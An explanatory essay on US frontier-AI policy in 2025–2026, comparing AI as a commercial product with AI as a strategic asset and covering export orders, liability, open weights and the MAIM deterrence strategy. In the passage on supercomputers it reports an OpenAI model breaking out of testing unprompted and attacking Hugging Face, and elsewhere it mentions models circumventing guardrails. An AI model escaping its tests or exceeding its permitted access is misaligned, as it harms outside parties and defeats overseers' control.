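# Governing AI as a Strategic Asset and Deploying Powerful Systems Safely

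## What changes when AI is treated as a strategic asset

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write, program, analyse and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Private companies build them, and for several years governments mostly treated them as products for sale, leaving each company to decide when to release a model and to whom. In 2025 and 2026 the US government began to treat them also as a strategic asset, which is something a state values for the power or security it gives. The state therefore tries to influence who owns such an asset, how it is used and how it spreads. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes the most advanced systems as having already moved from commercial software to "strategic national assets". American policy over those two years is less settled,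 and much of the argument about AI concerns how far this shift should go.

Training a model produces a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who holds them can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can watch how customers use a model, block some requests and shut it off. When the US government ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to keep two of them from foreigners in June 2026, Anthropic disabled both for every customer the same evening, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. A company could not do this with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, because the copies stay on other people's machines. The older term "dual use" describes technology with both civilian and military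 applications. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, compared advanced models with the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of such goods.

### Product and asset compared

Officials and industries can call almost anything "strategic" when they want money or protection for it. To counter this, *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), which covers cases from oil to AI, proposes a narrower test, under which an asset is strategic when it involves "important rivalrous externalities". An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction, which the buyer and seller have little reason to consider. It is rivalrous when one country's gain is another's loss, and important when the stakes deserve attention from a country's top leaders. A model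 that writes better advertisements may earn a fortune and still fail this test. A model that can break into a power grid's software passes because the people who depend on the grid took no part in the sale and a hostile state would gain by having the model.

Five practical questions have different answers depending on whether a government treats AI as a product or as a strategic asset. The table shows each approach in a pure form that no government applies throughout.

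| Question | Commercial product | Strategic asset |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release? | The company | The state, or the company with the state's consent |
| By what test? | Whether customers will pay, and whether the company can bear the legal and reputational risk | Whether release leaves the country stronger or weaker against its rivals |
| Who gets access? | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | State agencies and vetted organisations first, foreigners last or never |
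| Who is told of risks? | Customers and the public, so far as the company or the law discloses them | Officials and vetted partners, under secrecy rules |
| What follows a failure? | A repair, lost customers, perhaps a lawsuit | Withdrawal of access by order, an official inquiry, tighter state control |

Suppose a company has built a model that can read the code of a common operating system, find flaws nobody has reported, and write programs that exploit them. If the model is treated as a product, the company runs its own tests and decides whether to release it based on whether enough customers will pay and whether the company can accept the legal risk. It adds a filter against requests for attack programs, publishes an account of its tests, and opens the model to anyone with a credit card. A hospital's security team signs up, and so does a criminal gang posing as a security team. If the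 gang gets past the filter and locks the records of a second hospital, which was never a customer of the company, the company improves the filter, closes the gang's accounts, and perhaps defends itself in court.

When a model is treated as a strategic asset, it goes first to an intelligence agency. Officials measure its hacking skill on secret tests and ask whether a rival state already has its equal, and what the country would lose if the weights leaked. They give access first to military networks, large banks and power companies. This keeps the model from criminal gangs, but also from small hospitals, whose staff may not know how easily someone could now find the flaws in their software. The agency must also decide whether to have a flaw repaired or keep it secret for use against an adversary, a choice software sellers don't normally face. If someone finds a way around the model's safeguards,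 the state can cut off every user at once, including defenders who have come to rely on it.

When a model is treated as a product, some harm falls on people outside the sale, while treating it as a strategic asset leaves people who aren't on the access list unprotected and uninformed. Which is worse for a given model depends on how well the filter works, how soon other developers will reach the same ability, and how fast users on the list fix flaws that everyone shares.

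### Securitisation

Scholars of international relations use the word securitisation for moving a matter from ordinary policy into the right-hand column, by presenting it as a security threat that justifies measures ordinary policy would not allow. The concept concerns what officials may do once others accept their description of the threat, whether or not the threat is real. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June 2026 order to the company extended to its own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

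Davutoğlu argues in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* that treating AI as a strategic asset weakens public accountability. Security work tends to concentrate decisions in the executive branch, classify evaluations and reduce what outsiders can see, while democratic government depends on deliberation and oversight. She is partly concerned that if security agencies fix their arrangements before civilian rules for AI mature, the public will find those arrangements hard to contest, even though AI is used throughout civilian life.

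A dispute of September 2026 fits her description fairly well. The administration had kept its new framework for reviewing frontier models confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to publish it. There is a fair case for keeping the contents of a hacking test secret, since developers could train their models to pass it and attackers could learn which skills the government fears. The case is much weaker for keeping secret the rules that set who examines a model, for how long, and with what consequence.

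### Why frontier AI fits neither column

Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, presents the starkest version of the asset view in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* Daalder points out that the law forbids private companies to build, own or sell nuclear weapons and asks why a technology whose makers compare it to weaponizable nuclear material should escape control. The comparison is useful partly because it shows how the two technologies differ. States built the first nuclear weapons and never made them available to the public, whereas companies sell AI subscriptions to anyone.

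Private companies developed frontier AI and still own it. As Davutoğlu observes, the United States has reclassified what the companies produce without nationalising them. The state is therefore a customer, and its national-security staff sometimes get models later than the public does. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for the military and intelligence agencies, Trump told officials to close that gap. He also told them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Sellers of online software can ordinarily do both through updates and terms of service.

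Ball writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories. A rule that reserves AI for citizens would therefore shut out many of the people who build it.

Frontier companies raise private capital and sell to the public and to other businesses. A government that took over their work would have to fund it with taxes instead, and Ball estimates that data centres would require hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions. He adds that a country gains from AI only if firms throughout the economy adopt it, which is hard to combine with restricting access. *Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) likewise attributes the difficulty for governments to AI being privately developed and very widely used in both the public and private sectors. Enriched uranium does not create this conflict, because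 its value to a state does not depend on millions of people using it.

The third obstacle is that the same skill serves both attack and defence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale, saying that its hacking ability could knock out software in power plants, banks and armed forces. It instead gave the model to partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to repair flaws in the world's most important software, with JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft among the members. Some outsiders doubted that the model was so dangerous. Ball, who had helped draft the administration's AI policy, took the partners' participation as a sign that the danger was real, and noted that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank leaders to an urgent meeting about it. He wrote that such models are both weapons and the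 next big thing in software. Attackers and defenders can use the same search to find flaws, so withholding the model from everyone would also have kept it from the people repairing the software.

Mythos also fits both sides of the table. A company made the decision, as with any product, but it based that decision on the danger to the public and chose users as a security agency might, without any order from the state.

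### The shift in dates

American policy moved towards the asset column in stages, with some movement back:

- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes President Biden's AI order of 2023, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, as the law firm Linklaters recalled in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.
- July 2025: the White House publishes America's AI Action Plan, with 103 recommendations by the count in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).
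- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general sale.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government review of some models before release.
- 5 June 2026: Trump issues NSPM-11 on AI in national security.
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department bars foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5; it lifts the controls by 30 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reposted.
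- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- 4 October 2026: Trump names Jay Clayton to head a Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).
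- 3 December 2026: officials and the six companies set dates for carrying out the Accord, the first of them 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Talk of national power came before most of these measures. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science adviser recalled that Vice President Vance had gone to the previous year's summit in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The Action Plan of July 2025 presented AI as a race for global dominance and concluded that government should remove regulations that hinder companies. By January 2026 the Defense Department had a strategy that, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), made AI a central pillar of national power, and it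 planned to bring commercial models such as Grok onto its classified networks. Calling AI strategic does not settle who should control it. The administration valued AI for national power in both 2025 and 2026, but it left release decisions to the companies in 2025 and asked in June 2026 to see some models before release.

The Congressional Research Service reads the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as framing AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector" (a route by which an intruder gets into a computer system). An asset is worth spreading to one's own side, and the order has agencies help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. These may include "covered frontier models", which are models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) finds to be above a classified threshold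 of cyber capability. The threshold reflects the other view of AI, since a possible attack vector needs inspection. The Service also sees attention moving from AI safety, such as making systems act in line with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack.

Assessments differ on how much the order changed US policy. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) described the administration as adopting "a more cautious, custodial stance" because of Mythos, cases of models circumventing their guardrails, and a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use. The Congressional Research Service saw more continuity, because the order relies on voluntary cooperation and, under its text, the section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence. Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump had postponed a White House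 ceremony over his concerns about a similar policy, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

On the five questions in the table, the Service's reading fits the order better. The company still decides on release, and the order mainly changes who sees a model early and who learns of its risks. "Custodial" better describes the export directive ten days later, which overrode a company's decision about its own customers. The Accord then moved some way back towards industry self-government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

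There are four camps on frontier AI policy. The first would keep frontier AI a commercial product under general law, and the second would place the most capable systems under state control. The third would leave the models with private companies but require licences and have outside examiners check the developer's safety claims. The fourth wants companies and states to agree to slow development down. The camps disagree on five questions: whether tests before release can show which models are too dangerous; whether limits on access keep capabilities from rivals; whether a company can release a dangerous model in stages; whether the danger begins at release or earlier, while the model is still inside the developer; and who decides how the state uses AI, and who checks the state.

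## The case for keeping frontier AI a commercial product

The first camp would let companies decide when to release frontier models and to whom, under the same laws as any other business. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was responding to two proposals for public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies, and senior officials had reportedly discussed with firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic the possibility of the government taking shares or part of the profits. Thierer prefers to address AI's harms through broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulation.

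### From competition to national power

On this view, a country gains more power from using AI in its hospitals, factories, software firms and armed forces than from owning the single best model. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, say that the supposed race with China has no finish line, only continuing invention, adoption and construction. If so, a government that restricts access to a model to protect its lead loses much of the benefit of that lead.

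Wide use in turn depends on competition, because nobody knows beforehand which uses people will pay for. Thierer calls markets "a discovery process" and notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. Good evidence for this comes from Gertz and Kilcrease's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study with a different purpose. It reports that the success of ChatGPT and of the programming tool Claude Code apparently surprised the companies that made them. OpenAI's video app Sora attracted many users but failed because it cost more to run than it earned. An official choosing projects in advance would have to judge their prospects better than these companies did.

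The argument concludes that political control slows this search and protects the companies already in front. Thierer relies mainly on the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in to reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that set American airline routes and fares. Kahn had written that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public's interest with that of the existing companies, and he concluded that only abolishing the board would help passengers. If a regulator also owns shares in a company, Huddleston and DeHaven expect it to hesitate over any rule that would lower their value. Government ownership of an AI company also raises a concern about speech, since the government could pressure the company over what its model tells people about politics.

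R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* supports the argument with three European cases. The German state kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after 1996, and the company defended its old copper network while German broadband fell behind. The French state spent about $1.3 billion on extra Renault shares in 2015 to defeat a proposal on voting rights. The third case, Airbus, fits the argument less well, as the essay partly concedes. Governments quarrelled over its factories and delays cost it billions, but those governments had created a serious rival to Boeing where private markets had produced none.

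All three concern governments as owners. A company required to submit a model for testing remains private, so Deutsche Telekom has little bearing on such a rule. The airline board is a closer comparison because it regulated private carriers. In *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute extends the point to the government's informal security reviews of new models. He argues that a rich company can survive an unexplained delay but a start-up building an open model can't.

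### How far the computer and internet analogy holds

Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996. They recall one headline declaring that Yahoo had won the search wars and another about whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. A government that had bought a stake in either one as its national champion would have backed a company that later lost its lead. Swanson, in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment*, puts American investment in the internet between 1995 and 2025 at $3 trillion and credits it to decades of light-touch policy. The analogy is good on this point because AI and the internet are both general-purpose technologies whose best uses nobody could list at the start, and American firms came to lead the world in internet services while Washington mostly left them alone.

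The case for commercial AI is weaker on how the technology began. The internet grew out of a network funded by the Defense Department, and Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of big tech* (2026) traces AI's foundations to university research, government grants and defence spending. Private competition therefore explains only part of the American lead.

It is also harder to start a frontier AI company than it was to start a web company in 1996. A few programmers could do the latter, but a frontier developer needs enormous computing power and engineers whom rivals offer pay in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Gertz and Kilcrease count three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The internet became concentrated even though internet companies were cheap to start. Brookings' *Happy anniversary Alexander Graham Bell* describes how a handful of platforms came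 to dominate search, social media, mobile operating systems and digital advertising, and warns that AI is at a similar point.

Shops sold desktop computers to anyone, but Leicht's *Locked Down* lists supercomputers among the technologies that states absorbed and restricted. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about whether a frontier model is more like the desktop or the supercomputer. Unlike either, a model can act by itself. Leicht recounts how an OpenAI model broke out of testing, without instruction, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

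Thierer did not change his position after the attack. In late September, he and Nicholas Thielman wrote in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the new bill contained some of the most radical interventions ever put before Congress. Pethokoukis takes a more conditional position, that models and their makers should be treated in a fairly normal way if super-advanced AI is not on the horizon. The internet analogy probably depends on that assumption more than any other.

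### What the investment figures show

Supporters of this view often point to money. The figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Private AI investment, 2013–2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 |
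| Public money (different measures) | about $20.4 billion in contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | an estimated $184 billion from state guidance funds, 2000–2023 |

American private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times China's. This figure covers financing such as venture capital for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It excludes what established companies like Google or Alibaba spend from their own profits, as well as China's guidance funds, which the state sets up both to earn a return and to serve its priorities. Adding the public money to the totals since 2013 reduces the American advantage from almost six to one to about two and a half to one. This adjusted ratio is rough, since the periods differ and some money may appear twice, but it is a fairer comparison than 23 to one.

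Investment is also only an input to AI development. It pays for chips and staff, and its size reflects what investors hope to earn. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by just 2.7% on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. These votes are a poor guide to hacking ability or military value, so the gap in strategic ability could be wider or narrower.

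The adoption figures support this camp's case less well, because the camp itself judges national power by how widely AI is used. The United States has by far the most private capital, yet Stanford HAI ranks it 24th in the share of people using generative AI, at 28.3%, against 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. Small, rich countries may adopt faster, however, and the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of policy.

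### The security case for open weights

Some supporters also argue that publishing a model's weights makes a country safer. They draw partly on the example of open-source software, where anyone may read the code and many readers find flaws that a few employees would miss. Outside researchers can likewise run any test they choose on an open-weight model and study its inner workings without the developer's permission. This scrutiny should help find flaws, but it does less to get them repaired everywhere. Nobody can read billions of learned numbers and correct a fault the way a programmer corrects a line of code, and a developer's fix doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

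The other part concerns dependence. A cut-off like Anthropic's in June 2026 would not have affected a business that ran an open-weight model on its own servers. Foreign buyers have even more reason to avoid dependence. Gertz and Kilcrease found strong demand for "sovereign AI", systems that a country controls itself, driven partly by worry about relying on American suppliers. They cite an analysis in which open-weight models hold about 30% of the market and cost roughly 90% less than comparable closed ones. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, and Gertz and Kilcrease want the United States to encourage secure alternatives of its own rather than leave the open-model market to China.

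Swanson sees a commercial motive in warnings about open models. He suspects that Anthropic and its allies in AI safety would welcome rules that entrench one or two leaders and block newcomers. Even if he is right about the motive, the warnings may still be correct. No one can cut off a user who already has a copy of an open model, which protects criminals as well as honest buyers, and anyone with enough skill can remove the model's safeguards. Leicht expects today's frontier risks to reach open models on consumer hardware eventually. How soon depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and Swanson thinks the gap is now very small.

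### Where commercial incentives and security part

The main objection to keeping frontier AI a commercial product is that a company selling a model does not suffer all the harm from the attacks it makes possible, such as a gang's attack on a hospital that was never the company's customer. The American Conservative's *Copying China to Defend America?*, which is about chip exports, answers that buyers constantly use goods in ways the seller never intended, and that a manufacturer keeps no claim over a product once it is sold. This describes a chip or an open-weight model reasonably well, but not a closed model, which the seller continues to run.

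Such a company can therefore prevent some attacks, but it may lack a reason to pay for doing so. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safeguards use 5% to 16% of the computing a leading model needs to answer requests. In a crowded market, a company that spends this computing on safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. Competition is supposed to spread AI through the economy, but it can also weaken AI safeguards.

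The strength of this pressure depends on the buyer. Gertz and Kilcrease find that commercial incentives align best with security in sales to large businesses, the market that industry insiders expect to earn the most. A bank or power company answers to regulators for failures, has a security department to notice odd behaviour, and wants a model that behaves predictably. Developers competing for such customers therefore have a reason to build reliable systems. But these incentives only partly align with security, because a bank will pay to protect its own records and has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from attacking a hospital. Buyers also struggle to tell safe models from unsafe ones, since developers publish their test results in different formats and write them mainly for specialists.

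Consumers put weaker pressure on developers to make AI safe. They may worry about having their own data stolen, but they have little reason to choose a chatbot based on whether it helps people attack others, and few read the terms they accept. Government buyers care about a wider range of disasters, but they may also press a company to loosen its safeguards for military or police work. When a developer keeps a model for its own use, there is no customer pressure. Gertz and Kilcrease based these judgments on dozens of interviews and on reasoning about incentives, and they don't claim to have measured how any market affects safety.

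### What existing law and insurance can carry

Supporters reply that general law can make companies pay for more of the harm their systems cause, without the state deciding who may release which systems. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that policymakers should first ask what existing law covers and enforce it against concrete harms such as fraud. Breaking into a hospital's computers, for example, is a crime whatever software the attacker uses. But criminal law does little to stop a gang in a country that will not arrest its members, so this approach depends largely on civil liability, under which victims sue the developer for damages.

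Suppose a safeguard costs a company $20 million a year and prevents $50 million of damage to people who aren't its customers. With no liability, the company saves money by leaving the safeguard out. If it had to pay for all the damage, installing the safeguard would save it a net $30 million. But if victims recover only a fifth of their losses, the safeguard would save the company only $10 million in compensation, which is less than it costs, so the company leaves it out. Liability therefore gives companies enough financial reason to install such safeguards only if victims can usually prove their case and collect.

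At present they would often struggle. An attack may involve the model's developer, a second company that built an application on it, and the person who misused it, and Gertz and Kilcrease find little guidance on how courts should divide the blame. There is also no agreed standard of careful testing by which a judge could find a developer negligent. Gertz and Kilcrease want legislation to settle these points in advance, and they warn against a broad exemption like Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields websites from responsibility for what users post. This is a problem for those who cite the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s as a precedent, because it included relief from liability and their argument on AI requires firm liability.

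Insurance could turn a distant risk of lawsuits into a yearly bill, with lower premiums for companies that take more care. So far, some major insurers have instead added AI exclusions to their general policies because they can't estimate the risk. Gertz and Kilcrease propose that independent bodies certify models to give insurers a basis for estimating risk, which is similar to Ball's plan for private verification. Insurers can learn to price frequent, moderate losses such as fraud and stolen records, but they would have no record from which to set a premium for a single attack that shut down a regional power grid. The damage from such an attack could also exceed everything the developer owns, in which case the victims would bear much of the loss even if they were certain to win in court.

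## The case for state control of the most capable systems

The second camp wants the state to control the most capable systems before they cause damage that no lawsuit or insurer could cover. Its members have different reasons, but all argue that no state leaves a decisive weapon in private hands. Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, puts this most bluntly in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" must not keep. Robert Dees, a retired US Army general, makes the military case in *A retired general's warning* (2026). He points out that America builds its own ships and designs its own weapons, and concludes that it should not rent the AI it fights with from companies that can forbid some uses, as Anthropic had just done in its dispute with the Pentagon.

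Dees draws too much from the comparison with ships. Private shipyards build the US Navy's warships, while the government decides who may buy a warship and commands the ones it owns. The precedent therefore supports state control over the sale and military use of AI, but it leaves open who should own the developer. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. But The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* observes that Anthropic conceded the central premise of those who favor state control, that such a model is not an ordinary product, when it withheld Mythos from general sale as too dangerous for ordinary customers.

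### How much the state would take

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should seize the AI companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare". He was replying to some readers who thought his earlier column proposed rescuing the companies.

Senator Sanders's case for the public to own half of each large AI company is different, and is mainly about who should profit. He argues that the companies built their models from "our collective intelligence", including books, songs and computer code, without permission or payment (Fortune, 2026). Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes President Trump as saying that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026). Owning half the shares could give officials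 influence over a model's release, but not the staff or tests to judge whether the model was dangerous.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose nationalizing the two companies only if they fail financially. Each company's researchers would work in something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and its data centres would operate like public water or electricity utilities. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. They want a public service with open models and no advertising, so they can accept civil-service pay and fewer large training runs. A government trying to stay ahead of China would find both harder to accept. Financial failure also looked some way off for Anthropic in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that it was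 heading for its first profitable quarter.

A single national project would put the leading research under state direction from the start. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The White House has also compared its Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science, to the Manhattan Project, but the resemblance is slight. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the government initiated and oversaw the entire Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission instead relies on private developers, several of which have committed $2.4 billion of computing to it, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

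Other proposals would leave the companies privately owned but let the government direct what they do. The main emergency power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which a president can make companies put government orders first. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. The Cairo Review expects further control to come in stages, which it calls "soft nationalization". Officials would first require reports and evaluations, then require government approval for some deployments, and later have companies develop classified models and reserve computing capacity for the state. The Cairo Review expects outright seizure only after a crisis, such as a military emergency or a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which the Cairo Review interprets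 as contingency planning.

Townhall proposes that the president direct the companies through a second White House accord. Each developer would agree to spend at least 75% of its computing on serving users, leaving at most a quarter for building its next models. The outside evaluators promised in the first accord would check the figures. Dees wants the government to develop its own models or commission open-weight ones that it can inspect and modify. An open-weight model would free the armed forces from a supplier's terms, but if its weights were public, a rival's forces could download it too.

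The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, asks for the least control over the companies themselves. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May, declares that new model releases "are now national security events", yet he opposes heavy regulation and wants faster permits for data centres. His strategy has four parts:

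- **Awareness:** agencies hire experts and test frontier models themselves.
- **Leadership:** government and industry adopt AI faster, and the country builds its own supply of robots and drones.
- **Denial:** the state protects the AI supply chain from theft, tightens export controls and prepares to disable dangerous foreign projects.
- **Preparation:** officials plan for AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, and require adversaries to prove that they are not using AI to threaten Americans.

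Mahmood also says that open-weight models take an average of three months to match the frontier. If he is right, this limits what any of these proposals can achieve, because even seizing every American laboratory would give the state exclusive use of a new capability for only about three months. His fourth part is therefore more important than it looks, since hospitals and power companies would have to use those months to prepare.

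### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the most developed strategy in this camp, starts from what rival states would do to each other. It considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, and proposes combining deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

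Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, help companies protect their model weights from theft, and check that models have safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness means that a country should still use AI to strengthen itself. It would manufacture chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan did not cut off its supply, and bring AI and drones into its armed forces. However, *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It argues that a rival would not let another state build the means to dominate it, so the project would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

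They call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It works as follows:

1. One state makes a bid for dominance by starting a project that could give it superintelligence well before anyone else. The clearest sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their successors.
2. A rival detects the project. The authors think an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.
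3. The rival concludes that it is in danger whether the project succeeds or fails. Success would let the other state dominate it, and a failure of control could threaten everyone.
4. The rival threatens sabotage. If the project continues, it moves up an "escalation ladder" from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres.
5. The first state expects to lose the project before it pays off, so it gives up the bid or moves more slowly and openly.

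The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would survive to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM works differently, since the rival acts before the project is finished and doesn't need to survive an attack first. Both kinds of deterrence require each side to stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 for this reason. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise states against hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

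### When a rival would carry out the threat

A simple calculation shows what the threat depends on. Let p be the chance, in the rival's estimate, that the project succeeds, and L the rival's loss if it does. Sabotage costs c and brings a chance q of escalation to a war, with loss E. The rival sabotages the project if

p × L > c + q × E

All the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose p = 0.2, L = 100, c = 2 and E = 100, so that the rival thinks domination is as bad as war. If the chance of escalation is 0.1, sabotage averts an expected loss of 20 and creates an expected loss of 12, so the rival sabotages. If the chance is 0.25, the expected loss from sabotage rises to 27 and the rival holds back. The rival breaks even when the chance of escalation is 0.18. The later rows of the table change one or two assumptions at a time.

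| Assumptions | Expected loss averted | Expected cost of sabotage | Does the rival act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| q = 0.25 | 20 | 27 | No |
| q = 0.1, but the rival puts p at only 0.1 | 10 | 12 | No |
| q = 0.1, but sabotage works only half the time | 10 | 12 | No |
| q = 0.25, but waiting also carries a 0.1 chance of war | 30 | 27 | Yes |
| A cyberattack that works 30% of the time, with q = 0.02 | 6 | 4 | Yes |

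Critics first doubt that the rival would know enough to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a state could spread training over many sites or hide it underground. Even if the computers are in plain view, outsiders may struggle to judge how dangerous the AI is. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology anyway. This is a good answer about whether the rival could see the project but a less complete one about p, because the rival must also believe that what it sees could lead to superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that doubt that today's methods will produce superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States.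 A government that put p at 0.1 would leave the project alone however well it could see the data centres.

The speed of an intelligence recursion also matters. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that one might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the general condition that there must be a level of progress that outsiders can monitor and stop early enough to prevent systems smarter than people. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so that condition remains untested.

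The objection about red lines is that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A state can add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, and no single increase looks like a reason for war. In the example, the rival still has a threshold, since with q at 0.1 it acts once p exceeds 0.12. But that threshold depends on the rival's private estimates, so the leading state can't see it and may cross it by accident.

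Hendrycks and Khoja reply that uncertainty can make a state cautious. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons. Hendrycks and Khoja also draw a fairly definite red line at a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation by themselves. By 2026 the approach to that line already looked gradual. The Cairo Review warned that self-improvement has no clear starting point and would not arrive in a single moment, as the first atomic test did. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in November Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research.

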